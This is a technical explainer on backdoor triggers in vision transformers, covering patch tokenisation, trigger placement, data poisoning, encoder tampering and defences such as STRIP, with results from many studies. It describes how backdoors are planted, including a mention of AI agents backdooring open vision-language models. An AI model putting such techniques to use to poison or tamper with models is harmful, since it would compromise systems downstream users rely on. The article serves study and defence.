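# Backdoor triggers in vision transformers: how splitting images into patches affects detection and defence

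## How a vision transformer reads an image, and what a backdoor is

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into equal squares, called patches, turns each patch into a vector of numbers and relates those vectors to one another to classify or describe the image. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network. The backdoored network handles ordinary images correctly, but when an image contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, the network returns an output the attacker chose. Researchers first studied backdoors in convolutional networks, an older design that processes an image with small local filters. In a vision transformer, a trigger may fill exactly one patch, straddle a few or leave a faint trace in all of them, and much of the work on defending these models depends on how the trigger is spread across the patches.

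### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network first built for translating text, to pieces of images instead of words. Research on backdoors often uses the paper's ViT-B/16 model, where B stands for "base", the smallest of three sizes, and 16 is the width of an image patch in pixels.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. ViT-B/16 divides the photograph into 14 rows of 14 image patches, 196 in total. (In general, an image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² image patches of side P.) Each image patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which the network arranges in a single row and multiplies by a matrix E, learned in training. The product is the token, the vector that represents the image patch from then on. The token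 also has 768 numbers in this model, but the two lengths need not match. The larger ViT-L/16 maps the same 768 pixel values to 1,024 numbers. Dividing the image into patches loses no information, since 196 × 768 is again 150,528, but it could still make a trigger harder to find.

The network applies the same matrix to every image patch, so two identical patches of sky produce identical vectors wherever they are in the image. To record each patch's position, the network adds a position code to its token. Each place in the grid has its own code, a vector learned during training. The codes initially contain no information about rows or columns. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, neighbouring places had similar codes, as did places in the same row or column, which showed that the model had learned the grid's layout from the data.

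One more vector joins the sequence at the front. The [CLS] token, short for "classification", corresponds to no part of the image. It starts out the same for every photograph and gathers information from the image patches on its way through the network, and a final layer reads the class from it. In symbols, the input to the first layer is

z₀ = [x_class; x₁E; x₂E; … ; x₁₉₆E] + E_pos

where x_class is the starting [CLS] vector, x₁ to x₁₉₆ are the rows of pixel values and E_pos is the table of position codes. The table has 197 rows, because the [CLS] token gets a code too.

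### Attention

ViT-B/16 passes the 197 tokens through twelve layers. Each layer has an attention step and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron, and both add their results to the tokens rather than overwriting them. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) explain that attention moves information between tokens, while the perceptron works on each token separately. A trigger in the corner of an image can therefore affect the [CLS] token, and through it the predicted class, only through attention.

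The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Three learned matrices turn each token into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. These vectors form the rows of Q, K and V, with one row per token. The value holds the content that a token passes on. How much of that content another token receives depends on how well the first token's key matches the second token's query. The dot product of the two vectors measures this match and is large when they point the same way. Dividing these scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key (64 in ViT-B/16), keeps them from growing so large that training slows down. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each token receives a weighted average of all 197 values, using the weights in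 its own row.

Because the softmax is exponential, a single image patch can in principle take nearly all of the [CLS] token's attention. Suppose the [CLS] query scores zero against every key. Each of the 197 tokens then gets a weight of about 0.5%. If one image patch scores 2 while the rest stay at zero, its weight rises to 3.6%. If it scores 8, its weight is 94%, which leaves about 6% for the other 195 image patches and the [CLS] token itself.

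Each layer of ViT-B/16 runs twelve such computations in parallel. Each computation, called a head, has its own three matrices, so different heads can pick up different relations between parts of the image. The network joins their outputs (12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token) and mixes them with one more matrix. Every head in every layer produces a 197 × 197 table of weights. The row for the [CLS] token contains one weight for each of the 196 image patches. Laying these weights back over the grid gives a simple attention map, which shows how strongly each patch influences the network's output. More elaborate maps combine several layers. Both kinds of map are approximate, since a large weight on a value vector close to zero contributes very little.

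### The contrast with convolutional filters

A convolutional network has no such tables. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) explains that each unit depends only on a small neighbourhood of units in the previous layer, and that all units in a channel share one filter, the set of weights they apply to their neighbourhoods. A typical filter detects edges, and it responds to an edge in the top left corner exactly as it does to one at the bottom right.

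A convolutional network combines information from distant parts of an image only in its later layers. With filters of 3 by 3 pixels, each layer widens a unit's view by two pixels, so it would take 112 layers for one unit to cover the full width of a 224-pixel image. Real convolutional networks need fewer layers because they shrink the image along the way, but they still combine distant parts late. Vaswani and colleagues made this one of their arguments for attention, which connects all positions in one layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the distance across which each attention head in a vision transformer combines information. They found that some heads drew on most of the image even in the lowest layers. Other heads in those layers stayed local, much like early convolutional filters, and the average distance grew with depth.

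A vision transformer has to learn the importance of neighbouring pixels, which is built into a convolutional network. When trained on the 1.3 million images of the standard ImageNet collection without strong regularisation, vision transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of comparable size. They overtook those networks only when trained on 14 to 300 million images. Even the run that needed less compute, for ViT-L/16 on a public collection, would take about 30 days on an eight-core cloud machine of the time. Most users therefore never train a vision transformer from scratch, which is a large part of why backdoors in these models are a practical concern.

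### The backdoor and its trigger

Gu and colleagues introduced the idea of a backdoored network, which they called a BadNet. Their best-known example is a classifier for American street signs that recognised signs normally but misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary signs by less than one percentage point. They explain why this is feasible by describing two networks side by side, one that reads signs and one that spots the sticker, with a final layer that lets the sticker network override the other. An attacker usually has to keep the architecture the user asked for, so training has to fit both functions into one network's weights.

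An attacker creates a backdoor by choosing a trigger and teaching the model to respond to it. An adversarial example, by contrast, is a small change to an image that makes the model err by exploiting a flaw nobody planted.

For many triggers one equation describes the step from a clean image to a triggered one. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, use it in this form, apart from the letters:

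x' = x(1 − m) + tm

Here x is the clean image, t is the trigger pattern, m is the mask and x' is the triggered image. All four have the same size, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The trigger replaces the original pixel where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. If m can also take values between 0 and 1, the equation covers blending too. For example, with m = 0.2 everywhere, an image pixel of brightness 100 blended with a trigger pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120.

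A local trigger has a mask that is zero except in a small area. The standard example is a square pasted into the bottom right corner. Most papers call this type "patch-based", which is confusing because the square need not match the transformer's own grid of patches. A square of 16 by 16 pixels covers half a percent of a 224-pixel image. It changes one token out of 196 if it lines up with the grid, and four if it is shifted by a few pixels in both directions.

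An attacker who knows the grid can align the trigger with it to make a patch-sized trigger, which fills exactly one image patch. *PASTA* (2026), a paper about attacks on vision transformers, calls this type "patch-wise". The attack BadViT, for example, tunes the content of its square so that the network's attention concentrates there.

A spread trigger changes pixels all over the image, and so changes almost every token slightly. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses reflections like those in a photograph taken through a window. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a warp, a slight, smooth bending of the whole image. Because a warp only moves what is already in the image, the equation with the mask does not fit it. For such cases researchers write the triggered image more generally as T(x), where T is a fixed operation applied to the image x.

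Some spread triggers are easier to see than others. When Nguyen and Tran asked people to tell triggered images from genuine ones, reflections fooled them in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for pasted squares and 38.6% for warps, even though Liu and colleagues had chosen the reflection because it looks natural. Nguyen and Tran invented the warp, and their comparison covers only human viewers. A program that examines pixels or attention weights may easily detect a different trigger.

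### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker who can reach only the training data can poison it by adding the trigger to a small share of the images. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also changes the labels of these images to the target class, so the model learns to associate the trigger with that class. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct, so a person who checks them finds nothing wrong. Doan and colleagues assume a dirty-label attacker who poisons less than a tenth of the data and has no control over the architecture or the training. Poisoning a very small share can fail. Karayalçin and colleagues examined public backdoored models, and some of those trained on 1% poisoned data responded to the trigger only 40 to 70% of the time.

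Outsourced training gives the attacker far more power. The user sends a description of the network to a cloud service and gets the weights back, and a dishonest service can alter the data, the training procedure or the weights themselves. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the user checks the returned model's accuracy on images the service has never had. A well-made backdoor passes this check because none of those images contains the trigger.

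The third way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with a pretrained model. The attacker publishes a new model, or a doctored copy of a well-known one, for others to download and adapt to their own tasks. Adapting the model does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their American street sign model on Swedish signs, the new model still lost 25% of its accuracy on average when the trigger was present. Tampering has also become cheap. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), AI agents backdoored open models that combine vision and language for less than $30 each, although an agent that inspected the weights flagged every tampered model.

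Vision transformers are most exposed to backdoors today through pretrained models. Large systems that answer questions about images commonly use a vision transformer as their encoder, the part that turns the image into vectors for a language model. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that most users turn to third-party encoders, often of uncertain origin, because training is expensive. They add that an attacker can either release a bad encoder or poison the web data from which an honest developer trains one. In *DetectViT* (2026), the same group points to BadVision, an attack that compromises the encoder without altering the language model. One poisoned encoder can therefore carry its backdoor into many products.

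*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) provides some evidence on how careful users are. It followed 16,977 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as unsafe. Open-source projects referred to 3,757 of them (22.1%), and the recurring patterns in the surrounding code included no check of where a model came from. Many of the flagged models have unsafe file formats or hidden code, and not all are vision models, so the figure is evidence of downloading habits rather than an estimate of how many vision encoders have a backdoor.

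### Measuring attacks and defences

A backdoored model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on images without a trigger. Its attack success rate is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the attacker's target class. The attacker wants both to be high, while a defender who repairs the model wants to lower the attack success rate without losing clean accuracy.

The attack success rate depends somewhat on which images are counted. If a test set has ten equally common classes, a healthy model that ignores the trigger still assigns about 10% of the triggered images to the target class, because they belong there. Dabholkar and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the number of images that do not give the target output without the trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate over the whole test distribution.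 The choice hardly matters when the rate is near 100%, but it matters after a repair, when a remaining rate of 10% can mean either that the backdoor still works occasionally or that it is gone.

Detectors need a different pair of numbers. Suppose 1,000 images arrive and 50 of them carry a trigger:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Clean images | 19 | 931 | 950 |

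The detection rate is the share of triggered images that the detector flags, here 45/50 or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags, here 19/950 or 2%. Most papers call these the "true positive rate" and "false positive rate". Neither rate means much without the other. In one trial in the DetectViT paper, by Huang and colleagues, an older detector called TeCo caught 99.2% of the triggered images but also flagged 39.5% of the clean ones, which would make it useless in most products.

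When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. In the table, 45 of the 64 flagged images, about 70%, carry a trigger. If the same detector examined 100,000 images of which only 100 were triggered, it would flag 90 of those and 1,998 clean images, so only about one alarm in 23 would be genuine. Experiments usually contain a far larger share of triggered images than a working system would meet. The default in the DetectViT paper is 5%, as in the table.

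### Where a defender can act

The simplest place to check is the image itself. A pixel-level check tests or filters the pixels, for instance by searching for unnatural fine detail or smoothing it away. It doesn't look inside the network, so it needs no access to the model's weights and can run in front of any model.

A test-time detector also checks incoming images one at a time, but it uses the network's response to each image. It may compare the predicted classes for several altered copies of the image, or examine the vectors and attention weights inside the network. Huang and colleagues note that detectors based on predicted classes cannot handle a model that writes captions, and that detectors based on the encoder's output vectors miss a backdoor in the final classification layer.

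Before anyone uses the model, a defender can check it for a backdoor with a model-level detector, which must work without any triggered images. One common approach is trigger inversion, which reconstructs a likely trigger by searching for a small change that makes the model assign all images to one class. Other detectors check the weights for anomalies.

Repair changes the model's weights by retraining it on clean images, removing suspicious units or editing particular directions in its internal vectors. A defender who runs the training can also clean the data beforehand, but Nguyen and Tran point out that this doesn't help someone who receives a finished model. For all these defences, the hardest opponent is an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the trigger or the training to defeat it. Abbasi and colleagues want claims about defences tested against such attackers.

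## The same triggers on transformers and on convolutional networks

Attention allows a single image patch to dominate a prediction, so a vision transformer might learn a backdoor more readily than a convolutional network. Several groups have tested this by training both kinds of network on images with the same trigger. Some found a large gap in vulnerability and others almost none, and for some triggers spread across the image, the convolutional network was more vulnerable. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how many images the attacker poisoned and how much of the network was trained on them.

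### Training only the last layer

Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, compared seven architectures on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For each experiment, they picked a source class and a target class and added 600 poisoned images, about 0.05% of the training data. They trained only the last layer, which turns the network's final vector into a class. They measured the attack success rate on source-class images only and averaged it over ten pairs of classes.

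The experiments covered three attacks. BadNets pastes a visible square onto images and changes their labels. The hidden trigger attack keeps the labels correct and the trigger out of the training data. Its poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class, but the network's internal vectors for them resemble those of source images with the trigger. The third attack uses WaNet's image warp as its trigger.

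| Architecture | How it combines distant parts of the image | Pasted square | Hidden trigger | Warp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | Attention | 68.7% | 81.6% | 29.3% | 59.9% |
| ViT-Base | Attention | 69.6% | 61.4% | 41.8% | 57.6% |
| VGG16 | Convolution | 63.0% | 55.0% | 12.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet18 | Convolution | 56.2% | 41.8% | 26.0% | 41.3% |
| PatchConv | Convolution, then attention at the end | 46.2% | 38.4% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
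| ResNet50 | Convolution | 52.4% | 34.8% | 32.2% | 39.8% |
| ResMLP | Fixed weights between patches | 27.0% | 23.2% | 27.8% | 26.0% |

The two full transformers have the highest averages, about 18 to 20 points above ResNet50. ResMLP, which cuts the image into patches but has no attention, has the lowest average. The order is less clear within each attack. VGG16 comes within seven points of ViT-Base on the pasted square, and CaiT falls below ResNet50 on the warp. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so each single-attack figure is based on about 500 images from ten pairs of classes. Differences of a few points therefore mean little.

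The frozen layers had never learned the trigger, and the new last layer could use only what was already in the final vector. A high success rate therefore means that a small, unfamiliar square has a strong and consistent effect on the output of a clean transformer. Subramanya and colleagues suggest that transformers carry low-level detail from the image deep into the network. The experiment did not test how easily a transformer learns a trigger when all its weights can change.

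### Replacing attention

The seven architectures differ in much more than attention, and their developers trained them with different recipes. For a more controlled test, Subramanya and colleagues replaced the attention in ViT-Small with the kind of layer ResMLP uses. They kept the [CLS] token, the position codes and the normalisation, and trained both versions from scratch on ImageNet before running the same attacks.

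Without attention, the success rate fell from 69.0% to 54.4% for the pasted square, from 56.2% to 37.4% for the hidden trigger and from 27.4% to 20.4% for the warp. The average across the three triggers fell from 50.9% to 37.4%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 72.7%.

The explanation they offer concerns how tokens combine. In simplified form, the two versions compute

attention: uᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(x) vⱼ

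fixed mixing: uᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the content that token j passes on and uᵢ is what token i receives. The attention weights aᵢⱼ(x) depend on the image x, so a token that contains the trigger can take a large share of the total. The weights wᵢⱼ stay the same for every image once training ends. A trigger in the corner then gets only the influence that the corner always has.

The loss of clean accuracy complicates this result, since a less accurate network might also respond less to a trigger. However, accuracy does not track the success rate across the seven architectures. ResNet18 has the lowest clean accuracy (66.7%) and an average success rate of 41.3%, while ResMLP is more accurate than ResNet50 and much harder to attack. Attention probably accounts for a good part of the 13-point fall, but removing it only lowers vulnerability to about the level of ResNet50, a convolutional network,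 and does not remove the backdoor.

Work on adversarial examples has found a similar pattern. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) replaced one image patch with pixels optimised to cause an error in an unmodified model. They used the same training recipe for ResNets and DeiT, a vision transformer designed for training on ImageNet alone. The altered patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of the images and ResNet50 on 30.6%. The rate was 31.4% for MLP-Mixer, which also splits images into patches but has no attention. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, was also about as robust as the convolutional networks.

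Attention alone does not explain one result. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*, tested Vim, which cuts an image into patches but processes the tokens in sequence, using a running memory instead of attention. After fine-tuning on poisoned ImageNet data, the smallest Vim model responded to a pasted square 99.2% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the smallest DeiT. As with attention, the content of the tokens determines how much of each one Vim's memory retains, whereas ResMLP's weights are fixed. Mixing that depends on content, rather than attention in particular, may be what helps a local trigger, although neither group compared designs that differ only in this property.

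### Why other experiments find a smaller gap

Other comparisons let the poisoned data change more of the network. Doan and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on three smaller datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TinyImageNet. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *You Are Catching My Attention*, the paper that introduced BadViT, fine-tuned DeiT and ResNet models on ImageNet for a single pass through the data. Lee and colleagues did both, fine-tuning on ImageNet and training from scratch on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The results for pasted squares were:

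| Study | Share of data poisoned | Training on poisoned data | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanya and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.05%, one source class | Last layer only | 69.6% (ViT-Base) | 52.4% (ResNet50) |
| Lee and colleagues, ImageNet | 2% | Fine-tuning | 95.5% (DeiT-tiny) | 75.9% (ResNet18) |
| Yuan and colleagues, ImageNet | 10% | Fine-tuning, one pass | 96.3% (DeiT-small) | 94.1% (ResNet50) |
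| Doan and colleagues, three datasets | Under 10% | Fine-tuning | 96.5–98.5% (ViT) | 94.3–97.2% (ResNet18) |
| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Under 3% | From scratch | 99.4% (DeiT-tiny) | 100% (ResNet18) |

Two of the three ImageNet experiments show a gap of 17 to 20 points, both with little poisoned data. With 10% of the data poisoned, the gap shrinks to about two points. In Doan and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model is close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference to show. For the warp, all five of their architectures exceeded 98% on all three datasets. They concluded only that transformers are at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks, and perhaps slightly more vulnerable to pasted squares.

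The amount of poisoned data can also determine whether an attack works. When Yuan and colleagues poisoned 2% of the data with a white square, the attack succeeded on the smallest DeiT 94.2% of the time, but at 1% it succeeded only 0.02% of the time. Subramanya and colleagues' attacks worked with 0.05%, but they concentrated the trigger on one source class. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so 600 poisoned ones are a lot for the last layer to learn from. That layer was also trained for ten passes through the data, while Yuan and colleagues used one.

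Yuan and colleagues claim that transformers are especially sensitive to patch-sized triggers. In their tests, a white square that filled the first patch succeeded slightly more often on DeiT than on ResNet, by 2.2 percentage points for the larger pair of models and 4.8 for the smaller. Blended triggers, which are spread across the image, worked better on the ResNets. With the faintest blend in training, the ResNets responded to about 95% of triggered images and the DeiT models to only 21–22%. When the training blend was twice as strong, the DeiT models reached 91–95% and the ResNets more than 99%. The transformers' extra sensitivity to the square was therefore small compared with their resistance to a faint blended trigger.

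That resistance does not extend to every spread trigger or every training method. Subramanya and colleagues found ViT-Base the most vulnerable of their seven models to the warp. Lee and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they trained models from scratch on CIFAR-10, where the warp succeeded 27.4% of the time on DeiT-tiny and 94.5% on ResNet18. Across eleven attacks on that dataset, the average success rate was 62.3% for DeiT-tiny and 91.5% for ResNet18, although the plain pasted square worked almost perfectly on both. One attack, which gives every image its own faint trigger, succeeded on DeiT-tiny 1.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.95% of the time on GTSRB. A small transformer with little training data may fail to learn some subtle patterns. DeiT-tiny's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also about four points below ResNet18's.

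*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2023 survey of trigger properties, reports that backdoors are easier to plant when training from scratch, that the size of the trigger matters more than the share of poisoned data, and that success varies drastically between models. These findings are another reason to be cautious about single comparisons.

Attack success can vary more within one family of networks than between the two families. In Lee and colleagues' ImageNet test, the pasted square worked 35.3% of the time on MambaOut, a convolutional network with gates that control how much of each signal passes through. That is 40 points lower than on ResNet18, another convolutional network, whereas ResNet18 and the transformer DeiT-tiny were 20 points apart. Success also varied with model size, falling from 99.2% on the smallest Vim model to 82.4% on the next size up.

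A difference in training can look like an effect of architecture. When Gu, Tresp and Qin trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with one common normalisation technique, an adversarial square fooled the model on 51.3% of images. When they added a second, the figure rose to 71.1%, though clean accuracy barely changed. Most of the backdoor experiments compare models from different developers, so they cannot rule out training differences of this kind.

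On current evidence, a pretrained transformer learns a pasted-square trigger more readily than a ResNet does when there are few poisoned images. Based on the controlled swap, attention probably contributes to this difference. For spread triggers, which architecture learns the trigger more readily depends on the trigger, the dataset and the training.

### How a square falls on the grid

The number of tokens that a local trigger changes depends on its position as well as its size. Suppose the patches are 16 pixels wide, and the left edge of a square of width w lies s pixels into a patch, with s between 0 and 15. The square then touches

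⌈(s + w) / 16⌉

columns of patches, where the brackets mean rounding up. The same formula gives the number of rows.

Subramanya and colleagues used a square 30 pixels wide for the hidden trigger attack. With patches 16 pixels wide, the square touches two columns of patches if it starts 0, 1 or 2 pixels into a patch, and three columns otherwise. The same holds for rows, so the square touches four, six or nine patches in total. Of the 256 possible alignments (16 horizontal times 16 vertical), it touches nine patches in 169 (66%) and four patches in only nine. In 225 alignments, it fills one patch completely.

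A 16-pixel square is far more sensitive to alignment. It fills a single patch in only one of 256 possible alignments, and covers parts of four patches in 225. An attacker who edits image files can choose the alignment, but someone who puts a sticker on a real object cannot expect it to line up with the patch grid in a photograph.

Yuan and colleagues tested how much this matters for a backdoor. They trained one set of models with a white square 16 pixels wide in the top left corner, where it filled the first patch. For another set, they moved the square eight pixels down and eight to the right, so it covered a quarter of each of four patches. They tested each model with the trigger in the same position as in training.

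| Model | Square fills one patch | Square straddles four patches |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 96.3% | 91.1% |
| DeiT-small | 96.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet18 | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50 | 94.1% | 94.6% |

Moving the trigger to the straddling position lowered its success rate on both transformers and slightly raised it on both ResNets. Each transformer was then slightly less vulnerable than its paired ResNet. The white square's small advantage on transformers in this experiment therefore depended on its alignment with the grid. Still, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time in every case. A defence that only looked for anomalies filling exactly one patch would miss the straddling trigger, even though its success rate on transformers was only two to five points lower.

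Adversarial squares show a similar effect. When Gu, Tresp and Qin placed a square of the same size at random instead of on the grid, the share of images on which it fooled DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still above the 30.6% for ResNet50. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) compared the 196 aligned positions with the 169 positions centred on a corner where four patches meet. The aligned squares produced much larger errors in DeiT-small, as measured by the training loss, but a strong enough attack brought its accuracy to zero with either placement.

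### Moving the trigger after training

Moving a trigger away from where the model learned it often weakens a convolutional backdoor, even though a convolutional filter responds to a pattern in the same way anywhere in the image. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that moving the trigger at test time could sharply change the success rate, and *SoK* reports that convolutional networks sometimes learn a feature's absolute position.

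*PASTA* compared the two kinds of network by placing the trigger in many positions and averaging the attack success rate over all of them. For a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average was about 10%. For a vision transformer on ImageNet with the trigger trained at the centre, the average was 79.8% when the trigger was faintly added to the original pixels and 99.3% when it replaced them. The paper attributes the difference to attention.

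The two tests moved the trigger in different ways. In the convolutional network, a 3-pixel square moved one pixel at a time through all 900 possible positions. In the transformer, a 16-pixel square moved by whole patches through the 196 places in the grid. A move by a whole patch is much easier on a transformer, as a short calculation shows. If the trigger t replaces the patch at place j, the token is

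tE + pⱼ

where E is the matrix that turns pixels into tokens and pⱼ is the position code. If the trigger is an addition to the original pixels xⱼ, the token is

(xⱼ + t)E + pⱼ = xⱼE + tE + pⱼ

In both cases the trigger contributes the same vector, tE, at every place in the grid. Only the position code changes and, in the second case, the image content. If the trigger moves by one pixel, however, most of its pixels are multiplied by a different row of E, and some fall in the next patch. The network then receives vectors that did not occur in training. The transformer test left out these harder positions, which made up nearly all of those in the convolutional test.

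The 10% average is about what a model that ignored the moved trigger would score on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the convolutional backdoor apparently did not spread at all. *PASTA* also reports a test with ResNet18 on ImageNet, where such a model would score only 0.1%, and found averages of 5.0% and 7.5% for two trigger sizes. The backdoor did spread somewhat in that test, but only close to the trigger's original position.

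Even this test only partly matched the one on the transformer. ResNet18 shrinks a 224-pixel image to a final grid of 7 by 7, so one step on that grid corresponds to 32 pixels. A move of 32 pixels would be closest to a whole-patch move, but the test covered only the first 10 or 30 pixels in each direction.

The transformer result also depends heavily on the trigger. In *PASTA*'s main experiments, ordinary pasted squares the size of a patch worked 97.8% to 99.9% of the time at the position used in training. Averaged over all positions, their success rate was 14.5% on CIFAR-10, 14.3% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 1.2% on the full ImageNet, the last equivalent to working at only two or three of the 196 positions. BadViT's trigger, which is designed to attract the model's attention, averaged at least 99.8% on all four datasets. Attention can therefore carry a trigger's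 effect across the grid, but an ordinary square usually works only at the position used in training.

Strength and training position explain part of the variation. In *PASTA*, making a centrally trained pattern eight times stronger raised its average from 67.0% to 98.9%. A faint pattern trained in the top left corner worked well only in its own row and column, 27 of the 196 places. This may be because position codes are similar within a row or column, so a trigger moved along its row produces a token close to the one the network learned. Centrally trained triggers also worked least well in the corners.

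For defenders, the missing measurement is what happens when a transformer learns an aligned trigger and then meets it a few pixels off the grid. None of these backdoor experiments tried this. The closest evidence again comes from adversarial squares. Gu, Tresp and Qin optimised a square for one patch and then moved it without optimising it again:

| Model | Moved 1 pixel sideways or down | Moved 16 pixels sideways or down |
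|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 2.3–2.5% | 28.4–29.2% |
| DeiT-small | 0.3% | 8.1–8.4% |
| ResNet18 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| ResNet50 | 0.1% | 0.2–0.3% |

The figures give the share of images that the moved square still fooled. On DeiT-tiny, moving the square one pixel weakened the attack far more than moving it sixteen, which returned it to the grid. On both ResNets, the square failed almost completely after either move. Backdoor triggers are likely to be hardier, because an adversarial square relies on finely tuned pixels, while a plain white square moved by one pixel still covers 15/16 of its original patch in white. If backdoor triggers did behave like the adversarial square, shifting each incoming image by a few pixels would be an easy way to disable many patch-sized triggers.

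## Checks on the pixels: blended copies, frequencies and smoothing

Shifting an image is one of several defences that can be applied before the transformer divides the image into patches. Pixel-level checks are another, and they examine the whole image, so the division cannot hide a trigger from them. A trigger can still evade these checks if it is faint or resembles ordinary image content. A trigger spread over many patches is often faint in each of them, so the effects of faintness and patching are easy to confuse.

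### Patches and faintness

A vision transformer computes its tokens only from the pixels, so a trigger cannot affect the network without changing the image. The patch grid can help a defender search for a square trigger of known size. A 16×16-pixel square can occupy 43,681 positions in a 224×224-pixel image, but only 196 if the attacker aligns it with the patches.

The transformer might lose a faint pattern that is present in the image, but ViT-B/16 need not lose any information when it turns patches into tokens. Its matrix E maps the 768 numbers of a patch to a token of 768 numbers. If E is invertible, subtracting the position code from the token and multiplying by E⁻¹ recovers the exact pixels, so any change to the patch, however faint, also changes the token. Training could still produce a matrix that shrinks some patterns until later layers cannot use them. In DeiT-tiny, whose tokens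 have only 192 numbers, the matrix must cancel some patterns completely. A pixel-level check could still find a pattern lost in this way, but the pattern would be useless as a trigger.

An experiment with models that describe images suggests that faint patterns do pass through the image encoder. In *FreqDoor*, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026) planted backdoors in three such models, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, using a trigger that slightly alters the frequency content of the whole image. They froze the encoder and trained only the small module that connects it to the language model. The backdoor responded to 98.4–99.8% of triggered images from one captioning dataset and 54.5–89.3% from a more varied one. Because the encoder had never learned the trigger, its output must have kept enough of the pattern for the module to recognise it. The encoder in such models is usually a vision transformer,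 as Huang and colleagues note.

The usual measure of a trigger's total size is its L2 norm: square the change in every pixel value, add the squares and take the square root. If a trigger of norm T is spread evenly over 196 patches, each patch receives

T / √196 = T / 14

For example, raising every colour value in one patch by 14 brightness levels out of 255 gives a norm of 14 × √768, or about 388. Raising every value in the whole image by one level gives the same norm, √150,528. An attentive viewer might notice the first change as a slightly lighter square, while the second alters each value by the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

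Spreading a trigger this thinly defeats a check that examines one place at a time, but not necessarily one that adds up evidence from the whole image. Suppose the defender knows the trigger pattern, and the image is otherwise only random noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. The best test multiplies each pixel value by the matching entry in the pattern and adds up the products. The trigger shifts this sum by T/σ standard deviations, whether it fills one patch or all 196. In practice, defenders do not know the pattern and images are not random noise, so a check needs another way to separate the trigger from the image content.

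A local trigger can be as faint as a spread one. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, *PASTA* reports an average norm of 42.2 for a patch-sized pasted square and 39.2 for a warp. The paper's own patch-sized trigger, optimised to be faint, had a norm of 2.1. Dividing the warp's norm by 14 gives about 2.8 per patch, so the faint trigger changed its single patch slightly less than the warp changed a typical one. These norms compare each triggered image with its original, which a defender does not have. A small norm therefore makes detection harder but not impossible.

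### Blending the image with clean ones

STRIP, a detector from 2019, blends each incoming image with a series of clean images and checks whether the model remains confident. Two ordinary photographs mixed together should confuse a classifier, but a strong trigger should still push the blend into the target class. In symbols, with N clean images c₁ to c_N,

xₖ = ax + (1 − a)cₖ

H(x) = −(1/N) Σₖ Σᵧ pᵧ(xₖ) log₂ pᵧ(xₖ)

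where a is the weight of the incoming image x, and pᵧ(xₖ) is the probability the model gives to class y for the k-th blend. H is the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With ten classes, a prediction has an entropy of 3.32 bits if all classes are equally likely. If the model gives 99% to one class and divides the rest evenly, the entropy is only 0.11 bits. STRIP flags the image if H falls below a threshold that the defender has set using clean images.

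STRIP is only partly a pixel-level check. It alters the pixels and never looks inside the network, but its verdict comes from the model's predictions. It therefore needs N extra predictions for every image, and it works only if the trigger still activates the backdoor after blending. The patch grid makes no difference to the blending itself. The token for patch j of a blend is

(axⱼ + (1 − a)cⱼ)E + pⱼ

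where pⱼ is the position code. Blending multiplies the trigger's contribution by a, whether the trigger is in one patch or in all of them.

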